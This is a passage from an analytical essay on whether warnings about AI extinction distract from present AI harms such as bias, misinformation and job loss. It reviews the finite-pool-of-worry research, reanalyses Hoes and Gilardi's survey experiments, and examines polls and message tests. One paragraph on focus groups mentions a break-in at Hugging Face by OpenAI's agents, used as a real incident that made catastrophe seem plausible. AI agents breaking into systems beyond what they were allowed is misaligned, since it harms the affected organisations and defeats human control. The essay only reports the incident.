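
Price is more concerned with whether *Nature* was entitled to dismiss the extinction risk at all than with whether discussing it diverts attention from present harms. His rule, "big bang, low bar", is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This puts a heavier burden of proof on those who want to dismiss a risk, much as criminal courts put the burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person does such serious harm.

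Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggests the record of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that might threaten the whole species. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years is about a million times higher, although a ten-year probability and a rate per flight don't measure quite the same thing.

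A familiar objection is that such a rule would let anyone block anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price answers that people should rely on experts to decide which warnings are credible, and that the probabilities experts give for AI disaster are far from tiny.

The rule weakens any version of the distraction argument that treats attention to extinction risk as worthless, but it doesn't specify how much attention is enough or where it should come from. A critic could accept that governments must study extinction risk and still object if they paid for the research by closing an office that investigates biased lending.

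### Lobbying, competition and deregulation

Present harms may get too little attention for reasons unrelated to talk of extinction. Companies have long resisted rules on their products, and they have the means to do it. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen recall that when Australia proposed in 2021 to make technology platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country.

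Competition between countries gives governments their own reason to hold back on regulating AI. Newsom said in his veto that the bill could burden California's AI companies and hinder innovation in a competitive global market. He also argued that it overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as disruptive. His concern about burdening companies would apply equally to a strict law on hiring software.

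The clearest case is the attempt to stop American states from regulating AI. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, President Donald Trump tried to do this by executive order in December 2025, as part of a drive for American "dominance" in AI, after Congress had refused to pass a ten-year ban. By March 2026, with the midterm elections approaching, he had accepted some regulation on the issues that most worried the public, including child safety and electricity bills. On this account, political pressure decided which present harms got attention, and legislators did not have to hear less about extinction first.

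If the distraction argument is right, rules on frontier models should advance while rules on bias or surveillance stall. If lobbying or deregulation explains the lack of action on present harms, both kinds of rules should stall. This is only a rough test, because companies may fight one kind of rule harder than the other.

The causes can also be connected. *Nature*'s 2023 editorial argued that talk of all-powerful machines feeds the race between nations to build them. If so, some of the pressure to deregulate would come from the warnings, though less directly than most critics describe. To show this, someone would have to find officials who took up the race because of the warnings rather than the money or military advantage they expected from AI.

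### The charge in reverse

Some people who fear extinction think that attention to present harms is the distraction. They worry that legislators who have passed a deepfake law may feel they have dealt with AI. Some also complain that American conservatives came to associate the word "safety" with campaigns against bias, so officials in the Trump administration rejected proposals about catastrophe before hearing them. Another worry is that fixing particular faults in AI systems takes up money and talent and makes it easier for companies to keep building more dangerous systems.

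The evidence that attention to present harms crowds out concern about catastrophe is no better than the evidence for the original charge, and anyone who asks critics of extinction warnings to prove causation has to meet the same standard here. Brookings' commentary reports that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris AI summit in 2025, after conferences in 2023 and 2024 that had focused on safety. But it also says that policymakers tend to consider such fears overblown and speculative. If they didn't believe in the danger, attention to present harms didn't cause the shift. Newsom's decisions in 2024 seem to fit the claim better, since he signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophe, but nothing in his stated reasons suggests that the deepfake bills had made him less willing to regulate.

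### Where the camps part

Much of the dispute over distraction depends on an earlier disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examined that disagreement by using language models to break down the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. The study compared optimists with pessimists and traced each clash to the premises on which the two speakers disagreed. On existential risk, 40% of these root disagreements were about causes, such as whether people could recover from an AI failure, and 26% were about forecasts. Only 19% were about present facts and 11% about values. On jobs, 48% were about forecasts.

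This is mildly encouraging, because research can test beliefs about causes, and forecasts can be checked against later events. But podcast guests may not be typical of either camp, and speakers often leave their values unstated, although the researchers tried to infer them. The study also grouped people by how worried they were about a given risk, not by whether they thought talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. Timnit Gebru, for example, is alarmed about AI's effects on workers but dismissive about extinction.

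On the disputed points themselves, each side could say what evidence should change its mind:

| Disputed point | Should move people who think the warnings distract | Should move people who think they don't |
|---|---|---|
| How likely catastrophe is | AI systems escape control or help with mass-casualty weapons in real incidents | The dangers fail to appear by the dates forecasters gave, even as AI grows more capable |
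| Where the attention comes from | Frontier work uses new staff and money, or takes them from subjects other than AI | Officials or editors name work on a present harm that they dropped to make room |
| Whether remedies overlap | Audits and reporting duties meant for frontier models also expose bias or harm to children | Frontier laws leave out the systems behind most present harms and use up the time for other bills |
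| Whether companies gain | Companies whose leaders warn of extinction end up facing stricter rules on present harms | Lobbying records show companies using future risks to delay or weaken those rules |
| What holds back rules on present harms | The rules fail just as often where legislators never discuss extinction | The rules fail mainly where frontier bills compete with them |

People could still disagree about values even with complete evidence on all five points. Two people could agree that the chance of extinction this century is 1%, and that a city would lose its only investigator of wrongful arrests if a new office were set up to study that risk. One might accept the loss because so many lives are at stake, while the other might say that a government has no right to give up on people it is already jailing by mistake.

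## Survey experiments on concern about bias, misinformation and jobs

Extinction warnings could distract people most directly by making ordinary harms seem less worrying. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis in psychology, people can worry only so much, so when they become more anxious about one threat they become less anxious about others. Ekinci and Van Lange (2023), in *Lost in between crises*, trace the idea to a 1991 paper by Linville and Fischer. Other researchers used it to explain why public concern about the environment rises and falls.

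A rival theory, affect generalisation, holds that worry spreads. In 1983, Johnson and Tversky showed that the perceived risk of one threat could carry over to others. After reading that AI might end humanity, a person should worry less about biased hiring software if worry is finite, and more if it spreads.

The early evidence for a finite pool of worry was thin. Between 2006 and 2009, as the financial crisis took hold, the share of Americans who saw climate change as a very serious problem fell from 47% to 35%. But American politicians were also changing what they said about the climate, which could explain the fall. The first experiment, in 2004, involved only 14 farmers. Those who saw a forecast of a very dry spring worried more about the climate, and less about other risks such as political uncertainty, than those who saw information about past seasons. With so few people, one or two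 unusually anxious farmers could have produced that result.

### When Covid-19 competed with climate change

The pandemic allowed a much bigger test, because it gave almost everyone a serious new worry within a few weeks. If people can only worry about so much at once, their concern about climate change should have fallen.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, when the country was still in a fairly strict lockdown. Answers to three of the four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the danger to respondents and their families, the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People also became slightly more willing to agree that climate change was real and that humans were causing it. Asked which was the bigger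 threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose Covid-19.

People still thought climate change was serious, but it took up less than half as much of what they posted on Twitter. The share of UK tweets in the researchers' collection that contained the word "climate" fell from 0.145% before March 2020 to 0.064% between March and August 2020.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split between attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to Covid-19 and worry about it grew, attention to climate change fell but worry about climate change did not. They concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but found little evidence of a finite pool of worry. Their early poster on the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), lists about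 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When individuals became more worried about Covid-19, they also tended to become more worried about the climate.

Attention to climate change fell even more on Facebook. In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) counted every link that American users shared and found that sharing of climate content dropped by 80% in the spring of 2020. It recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires and droughts, then fell again.

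Some researchers found that worry itself declined. Like Evensen and colleagues, Beiser-McGrath followed the same people in the UK over time, but he reached the opposite conclusion in *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern*. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, a study of Twitter from 2019 to 2021, reported results consistent with a finite pool. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) measured the emotional language in nearly 24 million tweets. Tweets about the climate expressed less fear and anxiety when Covid-19 surged, even after accounting for news coverage, natural disasters and political events. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. Tweets are an uncertain guide to worry, though, because the most anxious people may have started tweeting about the virus instead.

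Almost all of this evidence is correlational, but Ekinci and Van Lange ran experiments. In May 2021 they had 402 people in the UK read a text about either the pandemic or the history of doors. The pandemic text made people more anxious but did not change their environmental behaviour or intentions. They also found no effect in a second experiment, on willingness to help refugees. These results don't rule out small effects, since the first sample was only just big enough to give an 80% chance of detecting one. Participants had also lived with the pandemic for over a year, so one more text about it may have added little.

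On balance, these studies suggest that a new threat reduces attention to old ones more readily than it reduces worry about them. Steady concern about AI bias or job loss would therefore not show that people still think or talk about those harms as much as before.

Climate change may also not be the right comparison. In Sisco and colleagues' data, more attention to Covid-19 went with less attention to climate change and terrorism, but with more attention to the economy and unemployment, which were connected to the virus. Extinction and biased hiring software are both about AI, so attention to one may likewise go with more attention to the other. But the comparison is imperfect, because the pandemic destroyed jobs, whereas a warning about extinction doesn't make any lending program more biased.

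### How Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction argument

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of AI catastrophe crowds out attention to present AI harms. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in all, each of whom took part in only one. The results appeared in April 2025 in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences.

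| | Date | Participants | What they rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 1 February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability |
| Study 2 | 21 May 2024 | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood and impact |
| Study 3 | 13 June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Capability, likelihood and impact |

Each study had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate risks, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read none. The researchers took the headlines from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the answers.

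Participants then rated statements about AI's existential risks, its benefits and its immediate risks, including bias, misinformation and job loss. In Study 1 they rated capability, or how likely they thought AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the problem. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question might confuse an outcome's probability with its importance. In Study 2 they therefore asked about likelihood (whether the outcome would occur within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). They used Study 3 to repeat the earlier tests and separate the three ratings more clearly.

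They also preregistered the studies, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. This makes it harder for researchers to search their results for something interesting and then present it as what they had been looking for. The three studies had 69 hypotheses in total, and each study included the distraction hypothesis.

### What the headlines changed

The table gives the effect of the existential headlines in points on the rating scale. A positive number means people who read them gave higher ratings. The raw P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant. A value shown as 0.00 is less than 0.005.

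| Rating | Study and scale | Effect | Raw P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
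| Immediate risks: likelihood | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks: impact | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The researchers adjusted the P values because they tested so many hypotheses. Even if headlines had no effect on anything, 69 tests would produce three or four "significant" results by chance. The adjustment raises each P value, so a result has to be stronger to count as significant.

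The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. The effect was modest, about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, and on the ten-point scale it was no longer statistically significant after the adjustment.

Six of the seven effects on immediate risks are positive, but only the 0.18-point rise in Study 1 clearly remains significant after the adjustment. The firmest result about present harms is therefore that extinction headlines made people rate them as slightly more serious, which fits the theory that worry spreads. But the same rating rose by less in Study 3 and was not significant after the adjustment, so the result is weak evidence that extinction warnings help the cause of people who work on bias or jobs.

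Hoes and Gilardi also found that people in every group rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them. Gilardi summed this up in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* by saying that people are much more worried about present risks. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* objects that the ratings show only that people think a catastrophe is less likely, which is reasonable when they are comparing it with something that already happens. The objection is fair, because people rated the potential impact of both kinds of risk about equally.

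It is odd that a catastrophe for humanity scored about the same as a wave of misinformation, since the catastrophe would be far worse. People may give a high number to anything they consider serious. If so, the impact scale would be bad at detecting changes in how serious people think one harm is compared with another.

### The one sign of distraction

One result in the table is what a critic of extinction warnings would expect. In Study 2, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. The raw P value is below 0.005, and the adjusted value is 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. That threshold is a convention, so a result at 0.051 is about as credible as one at 0.049.

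The drop also makes psychological sense, because the contrast with human annihilation that the BMJ article described should affect ratings of impact more than ratings of likelihood. In the same study, the likelihood rating rose, although not significantly after adjustment. A reader might well conclude that AI will probably spread misinformation, but that this harm is minor compared with human annihilation.

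In Study 3 the drop did not reappear, and the rating of impact instead rose by an insignificant 0.11 points. A P value of 0.45 doesn't prove that the effect is zero, however. To see how large a drop Study 3 can exclude, one can work backwards from the published figures:

1. If the headlines had no effect, a P value of 0.45 corresponds to a result about 0.755 standard errors away from zero. (The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample.)
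2. The estimate is 0.11, so the standard error is about 0.11 ÷ 0.755 = 0.146 points.
3. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, which is 1.96 × 0.146 = 0.285 points.
4. The interval therefore runs from 0.11 − 0.285 to 0.11 + 0.285, or from about −0.18 to +0.40.

By the usual standard, then, Study 3 excludes any average drop of more than about 0.18 points, including one as large as the 0.42 points in Study 2. It cannot exclude a drop of 0.1, which is what would happen if one reader in ten lowered their rating by a full point and nobody else changed theirs. The same calculation for the other ten-point ratings in Study 3 gives similar limits:

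| Immediate risks, Study 3 | Effect | Approximate 95% interval | Average drops it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | +0.14 | −0.11 to +0.39 | More than 0.11 points |
| Likelihood | +0.07 | −0.18 to +0.32 | More than 0.18 points |
| Impact | +0.11 | −0.18 to +0.40 | More than 0.18 points |

A drop of 0.18 points is only 2% of the scale's range, but the headlines also had little effect on opinion about existential risk, raising its capability rating by just 0.31 points on the ten-point scale. If that rise had come with an equal fall for immediate risks, their capability rating would have dropped by 0.31 points. The interval excludes a drop of that size, and one half as large, but not one a quarter as large. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the idea that any increase in worry about one risk causes an equal decrease in worry about the other, and weaker evidence against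 a partial trade-off. This comparison is approximate because the 0.31 estimate itself has a wide interval.

The estimate is less precise than a sample of 4,800 might suggest. With 1,200 people in each group and ratings that typically differ by about two points from person to person, the standard error would be closer to 0.08 than to 0.146, so probably only some participants rated impact on this scale.

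The results of Studies 2 and 3 differ by more than chance would usually explain. The raw P value in Study 2 was below 0.005, so its standard error was at most about 0.15. The gap between −0.42 and +0.11 is then at least two and a half standard errors, which chance alone would produce in only about one in a hundred pairs of studies. This calculation overstates the discrepancy a little, because people tend to pick out surprising pairs of results to examine. Differences in design may also have contributed. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, while everyone in Study 3 was American. Participants in Study 2 each rated one randomly chosen statement from each category, while those in Study 3 rated all of them. Comparing the British and American participants in Study 2 would be an easy way to check whether nationality mattered.

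The average of the two studies, weighted toward the more precise one, is a drop in perceived impact of about 0.15 points, with an interval from roughly −0.35 to +0.06. This average deserves little trust because the two results conflict, but it is a reason not to discard the Study 2 result because of Study 3. Study 3 is still the better guide for American readers, because the researchers designed it to check the earlier findings and had more data.

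Hoes and Gilardi report no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction, and their figures support that wording. The figures do not fully support the stronger claim in the article's title, that existential risk narratives "do not distract". Hoes was more careful in the university's statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

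### What the readers would otherwise have read

The existential group's ratings can show distraction only when compared with another group's. The control group is an awkward choice for this comparison because it read nothing. If critics are right that extinction takes up airtime, a story about it may have replaced one about a wrongful arrest or a deepfake. Comparing people who read about extinction with people who read about immediate risks is therefore a fairer test of the critics' claim.

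Suppose, with invented numbers, that the control group rates immediate risks at 7.0, people who read about extinction at 7.1, and people who read about bias and job loss at 7.5. Compared with the control group, the extinction headlines slightly raised concern about immediate risks. But measuring the effect of lost airtime requires comparing the two groups that read headlines. If an editor runs the extinction headlines instead of those about bias and job loss, readers end up 0.4 points less concerned about immediate risks than they would have been.

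The article by Hoes and Gilardi gives no estimate for this comparison, although it charts the average ratings of all four groups in Study 3. The blog post on complements takes the results to mean that extinction headlines raised concern about immediate risks at least as much as headlines about those risks did. If so, critics would have little to complain about, since replacing stories about immediate risks with stories about extinction would not reduce that concern. But this reading is a judgement by eye from a chart whose intervals overlap, and it needs a statistical test. Hoes and Gilardi have deposited their data in Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, so another researcher could run one.

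Even that test would settle only part of the question. If reading about immediate risks doesn't make people more concerned about them, perhaps because they are already concerned, swapping the headlines can't reduce their concern, but it could still leave them less informed. Someone who never reads about Angela Lipps may keep rating facial recognition as a serious risk without learning that police can jail a person for months after a false match.

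Study 1 also had no group that read five alarming headlines about something else, such as a disease, so we can't tell whether the rise in concern about AI's immediate risks came from the content of the extinction headlines or from a general feeling of alarm. If such a group rated those risks higher than the control group did, general alarm would explain the rise.

The same design could test the reverse charge, that attention to present harms makes people take extinction less seriously. One group read about immediate risks and then rated existential ones, but the article reports only how reading about existential risks affected concern about immediate ones. A commenter on the blog post made the related point that showing one worry leaves another intact doesn't show that the second leaves the first intact.

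### From five headlines to years of news

Reading five headlines takes perhaps a minute, and the participants rated the risks soon afterwards. In real life, people hear warnings repeatedly over months, from politicians and friends as well as newspapers. One session cannot show whether a small effect would build up with repetition or fade within the hour.

By February 2024 the open letters of the previous spring had been in the news for months, so many people in the control group had presumably heard that AI might wipe out humanity. The experiment measured the added effect of five more headlines. If the warnings of 2023 had already lowered concern about bias, the drop would have affected every group equally, and comparing the groups would not have revealed it.

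Longer exposure can change what people think about extinction. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a March 2026 Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. The event included a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions. Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and none raised it. Afterwards, the median estimate among the 89 people who completed both surveys was 70%, and 96% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority.

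These people had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and there was no comparison group, so the figures are weak evidence about the public. They do suggest that an hour or two of argument can move newcomers much further than a few headlines can. Kestin and Soares asked only about existential risk, so nobody knows whether the same newcomers went home less concerned about deepfakes or job loss. A distraction effect would be easiest to find in this group, because their concern about existential risk rose much more than that of people who read headlines.

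The results could depend on who takes part as well as on the length of exposure. Hoes and Gilardi recruited through Prolific, a paid survey website, and balanced their samples for gender and ideology. Such samples can still differ from the public in other ways, such as comfort with technology. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, so these differences matter mainly if other people would react differently to the same headlines. People with little interest in news might, because their views are less settled, and so might people outside the US and the UK.

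Another commenter on the blog post suggested that the finding may hold only for people with a superficial interest in AI, since those who strongly support one cause often dismiss the other. Strong supporters are a tiny part of any survey sample, but they write the articles and found the campaign groups. An average can also hide opposite reactions. If a fifth of readers lowered their rating of job loss by a point and another fifth raised theirs by a point, the average would not change, even though a fifth of readers had been distracted.

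The published effects are also based on a single combined rating of immediate risks. Extinction headlines might make people more worried about misinformation, which they may see as a step towards losing control of AI, and less worried about unfair loan decisions, which have no obvious connection to losing control. These changes would offset each other in the combined rating.

### Beliefs, worries and choices

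Hoes and Gilardi measured beliefs about AI rather than worry. They asked people what AI could do, what it would do and how much that would matter. A person can stop worrying about biased hiring software while still believing that it is often biased. Evensen and colleagues recognised a similar gap in their own climate survey and called for measures based more on emotion. Hoes and Gilardi also did not measure participants' attention, which was what changed most in the pandemic. A follow-up could offer people a choice of articles after the headlines and count how many picked one about bias. Ekinci and Van Lange used a similar method, having participants choose which social issues to read about.

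The ratings also didn't require people to make trade-offs, as they do when choosing which campaign to support, for example. Freire and colleagues accept the experiments as evidence against a simple form of distraction in individuals, but think they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

No other team appears to have published a replication of the experiments or a formal reply by late 2026. The three studies therefore remain the only direct test of the distraction hypothesis on public opinion, and all are by the same two researchers and date from the first half of 2024. The alarm of September 2026, when people inside AI companies put the odds of extinction above 10%, may have made headlines about AI catastrophe more powerful than they were in 2024. It may equally have left people so used to such headlines that reading five more would have no effect.

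Hoes and Gilardi collected some of the missing evidence. They measured 19 outcomes across the studies, but their article reports results for only a few. In Study 1 they asked whether people supported a petition for responsible AI development and whether they would sign it. In Study 2 they added questions on support for AI governance and policies. If extinction headlines made people more willing to sign, that would suggest the warnings encourage action on AI in general. But a petition for "responsible" development doesn't make people choose between catastrophic risks and present harms, so the signers may have had extinction in mind.

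The rankings would be more informative than the separate ratings, because ranking forces a trade-off and might reveal a loss that ratings miss. Participants ranked outcomes by impact in Study 1 and by both impact and likelihood in Study 2. They also rated the importance of other issues facing society. If participants who read the extinction headlines ranked present harms lower than other participants did, these experiments, which now count against the distraction argument, would support it.

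## Whether worry turns into political priority

Worry about an issue can stay the same while the issue loses political priority. Suppose a voter rates rent 9 out of 10 for seriousness, health care 8 and biased hiring software 7. She then reads that AI might end humanity, and rates that risk 7.5. Her rating of hiring software hasn't changed, so an experiment like those of Hoes and Gilardi would detect no distraction. But if a candidate asks for her top three concerns, she no longer mentions hiring software, because it is now fourth.

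Candidates have good reason to care more about the top three than about the ratings. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that when an issue has low salience, political elites and institutions influence policy more than the public does.

### How high AI ranks

Far more American voters worry about AI than treat it as a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters that the online magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI among their top two issues.

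These figures also show that voters who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity were hardly more likely than other voters to rank it among their top two issues. If 27% expected extinction and 25% expected it without ranking AI highly, then about 2% expected it and ranked AI highly, which is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among the other 73% of voters, between 5% and 6% put AI in their top two. Because the published figures are rounded, the true difference could be several points larger or could be zero.

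Extinction warnings are unlikely to be displacing much else if even people who believe them don't rank AI among their top two issues. But The Argument's pollsters treated AI as a single issue, so some of the 6% may have been thinking of their jobs and others of extinction. Warnings could have changed that mix without changing the total.

AI's rank also depends heavily on how many issues people can choose. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 1,119 adults on 8–12 October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 35% named AI among the most important issues for their vote. People could evidently name several, since 85% named the economy and 84% the cost of living. In the same survey, about four in ten registered voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for Congress,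 according to *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026). About as many wanted Congress to investigate the Trump administration, and twice as many wanted it to lower the cost of living.

Stated concern is higher still. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

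| What people said about AI | Source | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that it could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll | 73% |
| New AI laws should be a high priority for Congress | Sanders and Catalini | About 40% |
| Among the most important issues for their vote | EconoTimes | 35% |
| One of their top two issues | Jain | 6% |

The surveys differ in date and in whom they covered, so the table shows only a rough pattern. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but even then voters didn't have to say what should be a lower priority.

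In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. That left about three in ten for all other issues, including immigration, health care and every kind of AI risk. If a present harm such as biased lending has little political priority, concern about the economy is a likelier reason than concern about AI causing extinction.

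Senior congressional staff had expected this. In Punchbowl News' spring survey, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% of them thought AI and data centres would be among voters' top three issues in the midterms, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living. Staff who think voters don't care about AI have little reason to press for a bill on hiring software or on frontier models.

Voters may also find it hard to act on the issue. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. Someone who cares a lot about deepfakes gains little by basing their vote on them if both candidates seem equally bad on the issue.

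Polls from before and after September 2026, when insiders' extinction estimates alarmed the public, would be a better guide to crowding out than any single ranking. Quinnipiac asked in March and again in late September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September 53% expected more harm, little changed from March. So the alarm did not noticeably reduce concern about everyday harm, although other events in those six months could have hidden a small effect. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year before. Both questions measure stated concern, though, and neither pollster seems to have tracked where particular AI harms rank among people's priorities.

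Many voters did care about one present concern in the autumn, the construction of data centres. EconoTimes cites a Gallup survey in which 30% of registered voters rated it extremely important to their vote for Congress. Neighbours can see a data centre and may blame it for their electricity bills. This fits Jain's explanation of why AI as a whole ranks low, which is that a danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives.

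### Which messages people find compelling

If Jain is right, talk of jobs and children should move people more than talk of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues, from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, tested this. They want the public to demand AI regulation. They take extinction seriously but suspected that warning people about it was a poor way to get them to act.

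In a survey on 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. On average, each person saw each message three or four times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from giving every message a high score.

Of the six themes, messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, which were also the most consistent. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while those about inequality and mental health did poorly. Existential risk came last overall, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

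Weapons of mass destruction are a catastrophic risk, and they did better than two themes that are closer to present harms, so the results don't divide neatly into popular present harms and unpopular catastrophes. None of the six themes was discrimination, surveillance or deepfakes, so we can learn little from the test about the harms that critics of extinction warnings mention most. A campaigner against biased lending software can't assume that her message would do as well as one about children.

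Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of one could also make a big difference. A line about a chatbot that was "a good therapist" until its user began to doubt reality lowered the mental health theme's average. Without that line, the average rose to zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. Three badly written messages about extinction would have scored poorly regardless of what people thought of the subject.

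The scores are relative, so they provide limited evidence about distraction. A message can score well only if others score badly, and every participant saw a mixture of themes. The researchers would have needed to compare people who read about extinction with people who didn't to learn whether reading about it makes people care less about children. They asked which messages would make people likely to sign a petition or contact a representative, but did not track whether anyone did. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk of losing them to politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility.

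The low score for existential risk gives some support to both sides of the dispute. A theme that people find so uncompelling is unlikely to displace concern about rent or health care, and it probably won't displace concern about job loss either. But a critic could reply that every campaign about extinction takes airtime from issues the public would find more compelling, which would be a loss even if the campaign made nobody less worried about anything else.

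Other researchers have tested messages that combine the two subjects. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each line. The most successful script worked with men and women of both ideologies. It began with current problems (jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy), moved on to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, then to future catastrophes, and finished with proposals for regulation.

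The researchers expected that starting with current problems would help, but didn't foresee that they would also need a real incident. In July they tried to make catastrophe plausible by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives didn't. In August the researchers told the story of the Hugging Face break-in instead, and participants stopped dismissing the future risks as fearmongering. The researchers also changed other parts of the script, such as replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising, so the break-in may not fully explain the change.

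Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Campaigners for those policies may therefore not need to make people fear extinction. The result also suggests that people who care only about present harms will accept rules written partly for other reasons, as defenders of the warnings would hope.

A critic might object that the script opens with jobs, children and privacy, but only one of the six policies, more local say over data centres, directly addresses any of these concerns. The other five were government testing of AI systems, reporting of incidents, an emergency "kill switch", tighter export controls on chips, and freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing. A listener who worries about her job could end up supporting a kill switch and chip controls that do nothing to protect it. If campaigns based on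 such a script succeeded, present harms would get much more attention in speeches than in law.

Engagious published no sample size, scores or sponsor with these findings. Focus groups are usually small, and participants can influence each other. The tests can suggest what to say, but they can't show how many voters would agree or whether hearing about catastrophe weakened anyone's concern about privacy.

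The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) has better documentation. The institute, which promotes safety rules for advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. It weighted the results to match the electorate and reported a margin of error of 4.2 points. Many of its questions made respondents choose between two policies, so they seem to come closer to measuring priority than ordinary agreement questions do.

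Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. But both options in each pair dealt with advanced AI, so the survey doesn't show whether voters would put standards for frontier models ahead of, for instance, a law on hiring software. Other questions involved no choice between policies. For example, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, a proposal that sounds as if it has no drawbacks.

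The same survey shows how much responses to a forced choice depend on the alternative offered. 57% of voters chose to ban data centres in their area when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, but only 38% did when it was a data centre with safety and security standards and job protections. An advocate could therefore make a policy look much more popular by pairing it with an unattractive alternative. The institute published its questions, so readers can check the pairings.

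Finally, 74% of the voters expected AI to become a more important political issue. That is a forecast about other people, and voters could make it and still keep AI near the bottom of their own lists.

### Whether warnings make people act

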